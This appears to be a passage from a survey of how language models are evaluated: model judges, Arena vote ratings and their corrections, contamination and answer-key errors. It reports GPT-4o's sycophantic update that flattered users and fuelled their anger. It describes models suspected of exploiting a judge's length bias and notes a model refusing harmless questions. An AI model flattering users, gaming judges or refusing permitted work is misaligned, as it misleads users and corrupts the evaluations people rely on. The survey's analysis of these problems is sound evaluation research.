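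For violence and crime, the judges' safety verdicts in English matched 92% of the time and alpha was 0.60. For advice, they matched 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. The 74% is misleading because most verdicts were "safe". Two judges who each labelled a random 85% of responses safe would agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time.

Much of this disagreement is about standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges were more permissive. Individual judges were also inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one English response safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, even though the English version lacked one too. The researchers also noticed that this judge was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out.

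Giving judges a written definition of safety does not reliably make them apply it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges with policies that differed from the usual ones. For example, if a policy treats all sexual content as acceptable, a judge should stop marking such requests as unsafe. The judges mostly kept to the standards they had learned in training.

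The judges made better use of facts they had lacked. When Alloula and colleagues explained slang and events that were probably too recent for the judges to know, the average F1 score on those requests rose by 0.06. A developer can therefore supply some of the knowledge a judge lacks, but may have more trouble changing its standards.

### GPT-4o and the approval of users

A judge's blind spots do more damage when developers train a model on its verdicts, because the model can learn to exploit them. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer sounded and how highly people rated it. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar ratings. The models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that preference training raises assertiveness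 faster than quality.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

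Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts and released the update on 24 and 25 April. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and later said that launching it had been the wrong decision.

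The trial with users wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the update had added to training. Those ratings also record how someone feels about an answer at the time, not whether it served them well a month later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It hasn't published the sizes of these effects or a version trained without the new reward, so the claim that user ratings contributed is OpenAI's own assessment, not an experimental result.

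### Where preference is the right measure

The GPT-4o case also supports the use of human judgement, since the expert testers noticed something the numerical tests had missed. An evaluation of tone, clarity or usefulness is partly meant to measure people's reactions. If a user asks for a friendlier version of a letter to a landlord, the user can judge which version is better in a way that an answer key can't.

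People are also fairly reliable about faults that are visible in the text. In Hosking and colleagues' study, agreement between workers was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 96% penalty for sarcasm is partly reasonable, because few users want an assistant to be sarcastic to them, but the penalty of only 13% for a serious error is more troubling.

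### Reference answers and rubrics

When a request has a right answer, a judge given a reference answer needs much less knowledge of its own. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge grading GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It accepted only about 3% of the answers that people marked wrong, but rejected 15% of those they marked right, often for not being specific enough. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, the judge Qwen3-32B matched 92.7% of the verdicts that people reached when given a reference answer.

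*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares model judges' ratings of answer accuracy with people's, using Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance. Kappa was 0.78 to 0.82 between the most human-like judges and people, and 0.80 among people. The legal judge's results correspond to a kappa of about 0.74.

A rubric (a written list of criteria or a scoring scale) doesn't guarantee results like these. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policies. The judge, GPT-5.4, had a scoring scale, three graded examples and the policy text that the chatbot had retrieved. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.40 on whether an answer was grounded in that text and only 0.14 on whether it was correct. It also scored correctness too generously, averaging 1.44 out of 2 where people averaged 1.24. One possible reason is that the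 chatbot sometimes retrieved the wrong passage, so an answer could follow the text faithfully and still be wrong.

These studies used different questions and judges, so the gap between 0.14 and 0.74 doesn't measure the benefit of a reference answer. Measuring that would require the same judge to grade the same answers with and without a reference.

Direct comparisons exist for rubrics, but they measure bias and consistency instead of accuracy. Self-preference in the medical rankings barely changed, from 1.26 places without written criteria to 1.22 with five. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias persists when judges score answers against a rubric, and that it grows with answer length on tests of health advice and coding.

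Zarei and colleagues had more success with position bias. They had judges consider each criterion in turn before deciding, and allowed them to call the two summaries equal. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between verdicts given in the two orders by 44% to 65%. A judge can still be consistently wrong, and a reference answer protects against that more directly. But someone has to establish the right answer in advance, which makes the evaluation more like a benchmark and limits it to requests that have a right answer.

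## Can votes and win rates be corrected for length, style and selection?

Many requests have no right answer for a judge to check against, so evaluators still depend on preferences. Some try to correct the scores afterwards by estimating how much of a model's success comes from the length or formatting of its answers. Selection can also make scores misleading, as when a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result.

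### From votes to ratings

Each visitor to Chatbot Arena compares only two models at a time. To turn such votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, one of the statistical methods described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). It gives each model $i$ one rating, $r_i$, and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

Software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The leaderboard converts these to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying each $r_i$ by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding a constant. A model rated 100 points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 64% of the votes between them, leaving out ties.

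With one rating per model, the site can compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should win 76% of its votes against C. The site, now called Arena, originally used the online Elo method, which updates the ratings after every vote, so the order of the votes affects the result. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the research group that ran the site, announced the switch to Bradley-Terry and reported much more stable ratings.

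### How many votes does a small difference need?

If voters prefer one model 52% of the time, a few hundred votes could easily point the other way. The number of direct votes needed to distinguish a preference $p$ from an even split is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2}{4\,(p - 0.5)^2}$$

Here $z_1$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and $z_2$ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. For 52%, this gives 2.8²/(4 × 0.02²) = 4,900 votes.

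| True preference | Gap in Elo points | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 | 260 |
| 64% | 100 | 100 | 130 |

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses the same calculation with 90% power and compares the result with the number of votes Arena collects. In 17.6% of the pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the preferred model won at most 60% of those votes. The margin was wider in most pairs, but Lee thinks this is partly because clear differences attract more votes. An inconclusive result therefore often means there were too few votes, not that the models are equally good.

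The smaller evaluations of instruction data also can't reliably detect small preferences. Wang and colleagues gave their human raters 332 requests, which gives a test 80% power only for a preference of about 58% or more. With AlpacaEval's 805 requests, the threshold is about 55%.

A leaderboard can pool a model's votes against many opponents, but indirect comparisons are less efficient. If two models each have 1,000 votes against the same similarly strong rival, the estimated gap between them has twice the variance it would have with 1,000 direct votes. A model with 1,000 votes in total, the minimum for Arena's leaderboard, has a margin of error of about ±22 points.

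Models near the top are often closer than that. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) studied 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Reversing three carefully chosen votes changed which model came first, although random changes barely affected the ranking. This mainly shows that the top two were almost level. Across several datasets, it took 13 times as many changes on average to push one model above another beyond both margins of error.

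### Win rates at equal length

More votes reduce chance error but leave a judge's preference for long answers untouched. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, try to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They use existing verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo, which is both the judge and the reference in the newer version of AlpacaEval, and fit this regression:

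$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns a score into a probability. The first part, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the general difference between the tested model $m$ and the reference $b$. In the second part, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects this model's results. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. The last part allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of request $x$. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all requests.

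Suppose the terms for the model and the request add up to −0.2, and the length term is 0.6 because the answer is long. The model's predicted chance of beating the reference is σ(0.4) = 60%. Without the length term it falls to σ(−0.2) = 45%, so the model would be more likely to lose than win.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates:

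| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

The correction almost removed the gap between the concise and detailed versions of Mixtral and greatly reduced it for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 2.1, the gap shrank only from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, since asking for more detail can also improve an answer's content.

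Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although a gain of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). An older GPT-4 model with short answers rose 20 places. Many of the models that fell were open models with preference training, which Dubois and colleagues suspect had been exploiting the judge's bias.

Correcting for length lets a developer cheat by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters and leaving its strong ones at full length. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the corrected win rate rose to 25.9%, while the ordinary win rate was 3.7%. Limiting the size of the length effect lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

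Length control also needs both long and short answers from every model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests prompting models for longer or shorter answers where necessary. The problem is likely to be severe for models tuned on a single dataset. A model trained on CoT gives short answers to almost everything, so its results give little evidence of how well it would do with long ones. Length control therefore probably couldn't have made the 2023 win rates a fair comparison of the twelve datasets.

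### Style control on Arena

Arena applies the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model, based on the number of tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text in each answer. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 differ by only 0.02. The regression estimates the features' effects and the models' ratings together.

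Length had by far the largest effect, with a scaled coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Controlling for all four moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to correct for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. But a correction that suits one kind of request may not suit another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site stopped using style control by default for models with web search, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had interrupted with a comparison. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that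 wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

### Errors that no judge noticed

Correcting votes and win rates can remove the advantage a model gets from length or formatting, but it can't add information that the votes never contained. Suppose two models write in the same style and length, but one gives a wrong date in a third of its answers. If no judge notices the errors, each model wins half the votes and both get the same rating, with or without style control.

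Adding factual errors to the regression as another feature wouldn't solve this. Someone would first have to check the answers, and the coefficient on errors would then be about zero because they had no effect on the votes. That would show that the judges missed the errors, but the two ratings would still be equal.

A correction can also remove real differences in quality. LMSYS gives the example of a chain of thought, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. If voters choose the longer answer because it is right, the regression may still attribute part of its success to length. Observed votes can't fully separate the effect of length from that of correctness, so LMSYS proposed randomised trials of length and formatting.

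Records of what a model did can reveal some failures that voters miss. Since June 2026, Arena has had a separate leaderboard for agents that uses signals such as retries, file downloads and users' expressions of disapproval. One signal measures how often an agent's commands fail because of its own mistakes, based on a language model's judgement of each command's purpose and outcome. A failure that the language model detects can count against the agent even if the user didn't notice it.

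### Testing many variants and publishing one

Even a fair vote can give an inflated score if a company chooses which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million Arena comparisons and tracked anonymous models on the site between January and March 2025. It found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

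The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants and each gets 3,000 votes against similarly strong opponents. The standard error of each rating is about 6 points, and the highest of 27 random errors averages about two standard errors, so the best score will be about 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, it will be about 22 points too high.

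Singh and colleagues report larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected in a published reply that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

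Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, since the gap is only about one standard error. But a company that can publish the higher score benefits from chance differences, so the reply doesn't refute the argument. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about two standard errors.

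New votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from chance. If voters do prefer one variant, its advantage will last. Arena considers this a benefit of testing because it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will select for whatever Arena's voters like. Either could be right, depending on whether the winning variant gives better answers or only more appealing ones, which votes alone can't show.

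Companies with many models on Arena also receive more of its data. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. To test how much this data helps, they trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on each of three instruction mixtures for the same number of steps. They then used GPT-4o to compare each resulting model's answers to the Arena-Hard requests with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

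| Share of training examples from Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU fell slightly. Arena rightly objects that a model judged the answers to these 500 fixed requests, so the experiment doesn't measure what would happen to a rating based on human votes. The MMLU scores also don't prove that the trained model merely overfitted, because multiple-choice questions can't show whether it became better at the tasks Arena's users bring. The result resembles WildChat's effect in Tülu 3, where conversations with real users also mattered most for a preference score.

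Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that any developer could test private variants if the site had room, and that it had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models. It did agree to label some scores as provisional. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April, a model tested anonymously has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the released version. This deals with scores that were high by chance. Developers can still test several variants and withdraw them without publishing the scores, a practice Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to forbid.

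### The Llama 4 Maverick case

New votes can't correct a model's score if the company releases a different version from the one people voted on. In April 2025, the Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard turned out to be an experimental version. Arena, quoted in Willison (2025), called it a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to the site and changed its rules.

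In a later experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare 22 models, and the public version was one of the weakest. They didn't test the experimental version, so this doesn't measure how much the customisation had helped.

Style control might have removed some of the experimental version's advantage, but it wouldn't have made the score apply to the public model. The 2026 policy addresses this problem more directly by requiring a company that shows a model on Arena before its general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

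### Similar models and changing voters

Bradley-Terry ratings assume that the rating gap between two models predicts their direct results equally well for every pair. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, a gap of 105 Elo points, but their results against other models implied 60.3%, or 73 points.

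The researchers measure this by multiplying the rating gap by a factor $k$, with $k = 1$ for unrelated models. The factor was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With a factor of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 suggested the same pattern, though less conclusively.

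A likely explanation is that similar models give similar answers, so voters judge them by the few details that differ. When the answers differ in many ways, personal taste has more influence. The correction hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, but it matters to a developer checking whether a new version is better than the old one. Copies of one base model tuned on different datasets may also be similar, so comparing them directly should be more informative than comparing their separate win rates against a third model.

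Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The increase also appeared among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain it.

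Relative judgements were much more stable. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. A model's rank against unchanged rivals can therefore remain meaningful even as its approval rate falls. Comparing approval rates from different years requires some unchanged models in both. When Chen and colleagues used other models' results to adjust for the general trend, the average monthly increase dropped from 1.40 points to 0.19.

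A single rating also depends on what voters ask. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Defines "Best"?* that about 30% of the requests in a set of 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 concerned programming and related subjects, and that rankings varied between topics. More than 1,000 requests were only greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these comparisons, although the answers often barely differed.

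### The choice of reference model

A model judge's ranking also depends on the reference model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models from the middle of the ranking generally made the best references, and that the choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The ranking put 98% of model pairs in the same order as a full set of comparisons between all the models when Gemma 3 27B was the reference, but only 91% when the reference was o3, the strongest model.

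A request helps to separate two models only if the judge gives them different verdicts against the reference. On average, this happened for 61% of requests with o3 Mini as the reference and 45% with o3. A one-sided test needs 617 such requests to detect a 55% preference between two models with 80% power. That means about 1,010 requests in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3, but the version of Arena-Hard used here has only 750.

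## How far can the benchmarks themselves be trusted?

A model can score low on a benchmark because it answers in the wrong format, or high because it was trained on questions much like the test's. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Researchers who conclude that judges miss differences in ability usually treat benchmark scores as the truth, so these errors can affect their conclusions.

### Scores that depend on the answer format

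LLaMA 7B tuned on SuperNI scored 3.3% on BIG-Bench Hard when asked to write out its steps, but 37.4% when asked for only the answer. This suggests that tuning weakened the model's habit of writing out steps more than its ability to solve the problems.

Prompt format can also make tuning look more useful than it was. In the full results from Wang and colleagues, the base model Pythia 6.9B scored 0% on BIG-Bench Hard when prompted for only the answer and 28.1% when prompted for reasoning steps. After training on the human and GPT mixture, it scored 31.7% and 29.2%, a gain of about 32 points with the first prompt format but only 1 point with the second. The score of exactly zero is suspicious, because many of the tasks offer a few fixed choices and guessing would get some of them right.

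Even the MMLU gains depend on the prompt. The main results came from prompts without solved examples, but Wang and colleagues also ran the test with five. These are the changes from the base LLaMA 13B, in points:

| Training data | No solved examples | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN v2 | +8.3 | +4.8 |
| SuperNI | +7.4 | +3.9 |
| ShareGPT | +7.0 | +1.3 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | +4.6 | +0.7 |
| OpenAssistant | +1.0 | −9.7 |

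Training on FLAN v2 still helps when the prompt shows the format, so the model learned more from it than the format. Most of the gain from ShareGPT disappears with such prompts, which largely explains why Gudibande and colleagues, who included five examples in the prompt, found no gain from similar data.

Benchmark scores also depend on how the scoring program finds the final answer. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the base model Qwen-2.5 7B scored 4.2% on the mathematics test MATH-500 under strict rules for finding the answer and 61.8% under relaxed ones. Instruction tuning raised the score to 93.6%, a gain of 89 points over the strict base score but only 32 over the relaxed one.

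Larger and more recent models have the same problem. In the *Tülu 3* results, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 34.2% on DROP, a reading test, while the 7B model from the same family scored 54.4%. Lambert and colleagues say that many of the lowest scores came from models that failed to follow the format of the solved examples or made other repetitive errors. This probably explains the 72B model's low score.

Researchers can catch many of these cases by trying more than one prompt and reading some of the answers marked wrong. Strict scoring is still useful to developers whose software has to read the model's output, because they need the right format as well as the right answer.

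### How a test for contamination works

A model trained on test questions can score well by remembering them. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues counted a test question as overlapping if runs of eight tokens shared with the training data covered more than half of it. This test catches some altered copies and misses others.

Take an invented test question: "A baker makes 24 rolls every morning and sells most of them before noon. If 5 rolls remain, how many did she sell?" If each word or number is one token and punctuation doesn't count, the question has 23 tokens. Here is how the method treats three possible training requests:

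| Training request | Matched tokens | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| The same, with 7 rolls remaining | 15 of 23 (65%) | Yes |
| The same, with 36 rolls made and 7 remaining | 11 of 23 (48%) | No |
| "Each day a bakery bakes 24 rolls. By midday 5 are left. How many has it sold?" | 0 of 23 | No |

In the first request, the 15 tokens before the changed number match. The 7 tokens after it also match, but that run is too short to count. Changing the other number as well breaks up the longer run and lowers the match to just below half. The third request is for the same calculation but shares no run of eight tokens.

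Besides the 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR mentioned earlier, the researchers removed the 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations that overlapped with safety tests. Data from real users can contain test questions too.

The share of training data removed is a poor measure of how much of a test was exposed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check of post-training data against 30 benchmarks that compared meaning as well as wording. It removed only 0.09% of the examples, but those 20,671 examples matched 1,808 test questions, 6.0% of the total. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a much lower rate, at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the training data, but its scan looked only for shared runs of eight tokens. The report acknowledges that such a scan can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

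### Reworded test questions

Lambert and colleagues also tried to find paraphrases by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They found it hard to tell reworded test questions from different questions on the same subject.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates. These are training examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words, or a more general task that includes it. The researchers used embeddings to find likely matches and then had a language model examine them. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. None of the published decontamination methods they tried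 removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates on its own.

The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that almost any large collection of code will include. A model that learns this from such a collection has gained a useful skill, even if the benchmark can no longer measure how the model handles an unfamiliar problem.

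A more serious case was ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of its questions in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error the developers have since fixed.

To measure the effect of semantic duplicates, researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Memory of particular questions can't explain the gain on the half left out of training, so the model must have learned how to handle this type of question. Its accuracy on TrueDetective, a related test, didn't change, but that test may be too hard to reveal an improvement, since Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it.

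In a more realistic experiment, reworded questions made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for natural data. Accuracy on the held-out MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. This is good evidence that a small amount of contamination can raise benchmark scores. It doesn't show that Olmo 3's own MuSR score was too high, because the researchers found no MuSR duplicates in the data they searched.

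### Can a dataset teach reasoning?

Developers can remove every copy of a test's questions and still choose training data that resembles the test. For example, Tülu 3 includes persona examples that cover IFEval's 25 types of constraint. A high score then shows that the model can do this kind of task, but the skill may be narrower than the benchmark's name suggests.

Hassid and colleagues took this to an extreme by training models that had no pretraining at all. They gave Qwen-2.5 models random weights, then trained them on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions in either mathematics or competitive programming. The creators of both datasets had already filtered out questions that resembled the benchmarks, using language models to compare them. These are the percentages of problems that the 7-billion-parameter versions solved on a single try:

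| Model | MATH-500 | Contest mathematics | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no tuning (relaxed scoring) | 61.8 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| Tuned without pretraining | 79.5 | 27.1 | 44.4 |
| Tuned after 10 billion tokens of pretraining | 88.0 | 39.2 | 52.3 |
| Tuned after full pretraining | 93.6 | 47.9 | 58.7 |

The models without pretraining did far better than the untuned base models on contest mathematics and LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. They had no earlier abilities for tuning to bring out, so their skill must have come from the tuning data. This is evidence against the strongest form of the superficial alignment hypothesis. It doesn't conflict with *s1*, where 1,000 examples were enough to improve a model that had already been through pretraining and instruction tuning, because the models without pretraining were trained on far more data, a hundred billion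 tokens.

Models trained on mathematics did poorly at coding, and models trained on coding did poorly at mathematics, even after full pretraining. Format could again explain some of this failure, since a model trained only on mathematics solutions may not return a program in the form the test expects. But Guha and colleagues also found that mathematics questions raised coding scores much less than coding questions did.

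Hassid and colleagues conclude that current post-training mainly fits models to the kinds of task developers will test them on. Their experiments support this for mathematics and competitive programming, which need little knowledge of the world. They didn't test reinforcement learning or mixtures of subjects, either of which might produce broader skills.

For someone choosing a dataset, "raises scores on contest mathematics" is therefore a safer description than "teaches reasoning", which needs evidence from tasks that differ from the training data in subject and form. The gain in software engineering after training on office tasks is such evidence, although it comes from one model.

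### Mistakes in the answer key

A benchmark's answer key can contain mistakes made by the people or models that wrote it. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, the errors turned out to be in the specialists' own solutions. Each time, the model's answer matched the corrected solution.

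Mistakes like these matter most for the strongest models. If 4 of the 50 answers in an answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 92%, while a weaker model gets credit whenever it makes the same mistake as the key. Near the top of a benchmark, differences between models can come mostly from errors in the key.

Checking only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it, because answers wrongly marked correct go unchecked. This risk is small in *TheoPhysEval*, because two people or models are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number by accident, but it is larger with multiple-choice questions.

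Ambiguous questions cause similar trouble. Chandra and colleagues discovered after the final runs that two of their prompts hadn't fully specified the conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found far more faults in questions that were supposed to be easy. They wrote families of closely related questions and had people try one question from each. Of the 251 families that people could reliably solve, a later audit removed 115 (46%) for problems such as ambiguity, wrong answers in the key or grading difficulties. This rate can't be applied to ordinary benchmarks, because the researchers had kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, and a wrong key will make even a perfect model appear to fail. Any benchmark built from models' failures therefore needs an especially careful check.

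### One correct answer or sixteen

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each setting. Claude Opus 5.5 solved one problem without web search but gave no valid answer to the same problem with it. One run per setting isn't enough to tell whether the search tool or chance caused the difference.

Kelly and colleagues measured consistency directly. Their final test has 136 families of four questions, and each model answered every question six times. If a model gets question $j$ right $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the family is

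$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{C(c_j, 4)}{C(6, 4)}$$

This is the probability that four tries at each question, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. Suppose a model answers three of the four questions correctly every time and misses the other once. It gets 23 of its 24 answers right, or 96%, but its consistency score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 = 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on consistency. Small differences between models on single tries became much larger on consistency. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 7 points on single tries (97.8% against 91.2%) and by 29 on consistency (92.4% against 63.0%). Refusals of harmless questions account for about 4 points of that gap.

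If every try had the same independent chance of failure, a model with 97.8% accuracy would answer a question correctly on all sixteen tries only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model never got right, and the other half from those it got right only some of the time. An average score doesn't distinguish between these two problems, even though more training examples might fix the first without fixing the second.

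The researchers chose questions that models had found difficult, so these figures don't describe everyday use. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, but the instruction datasets discussed here mostly teach text skills. The top nine models had consistency scores of 83% to 97% on the text-only families.

Few studies of instruction data measure consistency. In the 2023 comparison, training on GPT4-Alpaca raised the model's chance of writing at least one correct program in ten tries but slightly lowered its chance of writing one in a single try. A test that required several correct programs in a row might have ranked the datasets differently again.

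### What each measure can detect

The table assumes that the benchmark's questions are new to the model and that judges have no reference answer.

| Skill | Benchmark | Model judge | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Correct recall, if the scoring suits the model's answer format | Some errors, limited by the judge's own knowledge | Errors that the rater knows about or takes time to check |
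| Mathematics and reasoning | Correct final answers, but not always sound steps | Obvious gaps in an argument; subtle mistakes often get through | Little, unless the raters are experts |
| Coding | Programs that fail the tests, but not faults the tests leave out | Readability and some bugs | Usefulness to a programmer who runs the code |
| Precise instructions | Broken constraints that a program can check | Broken constraints, less reliably than a program | Visible mistakes, if raters look for them |
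| Writing and everyday advice | Very little | Broad differences, mixed with effects of length, tone and position | What people like, but not whether the advice works |
| Safety | Harmful answers and over-refusal, if the test includes both kinds of request | Clear refusals; judges disagree about borderline advice | Clear refusals and an unpleasant tone |
| Consistency | Unsteady answers, if researchers repeat and reword the questions | Unsteady quality over repeated answers, blurred by the judge's own changes of verdict | Very little at an affordable cost |
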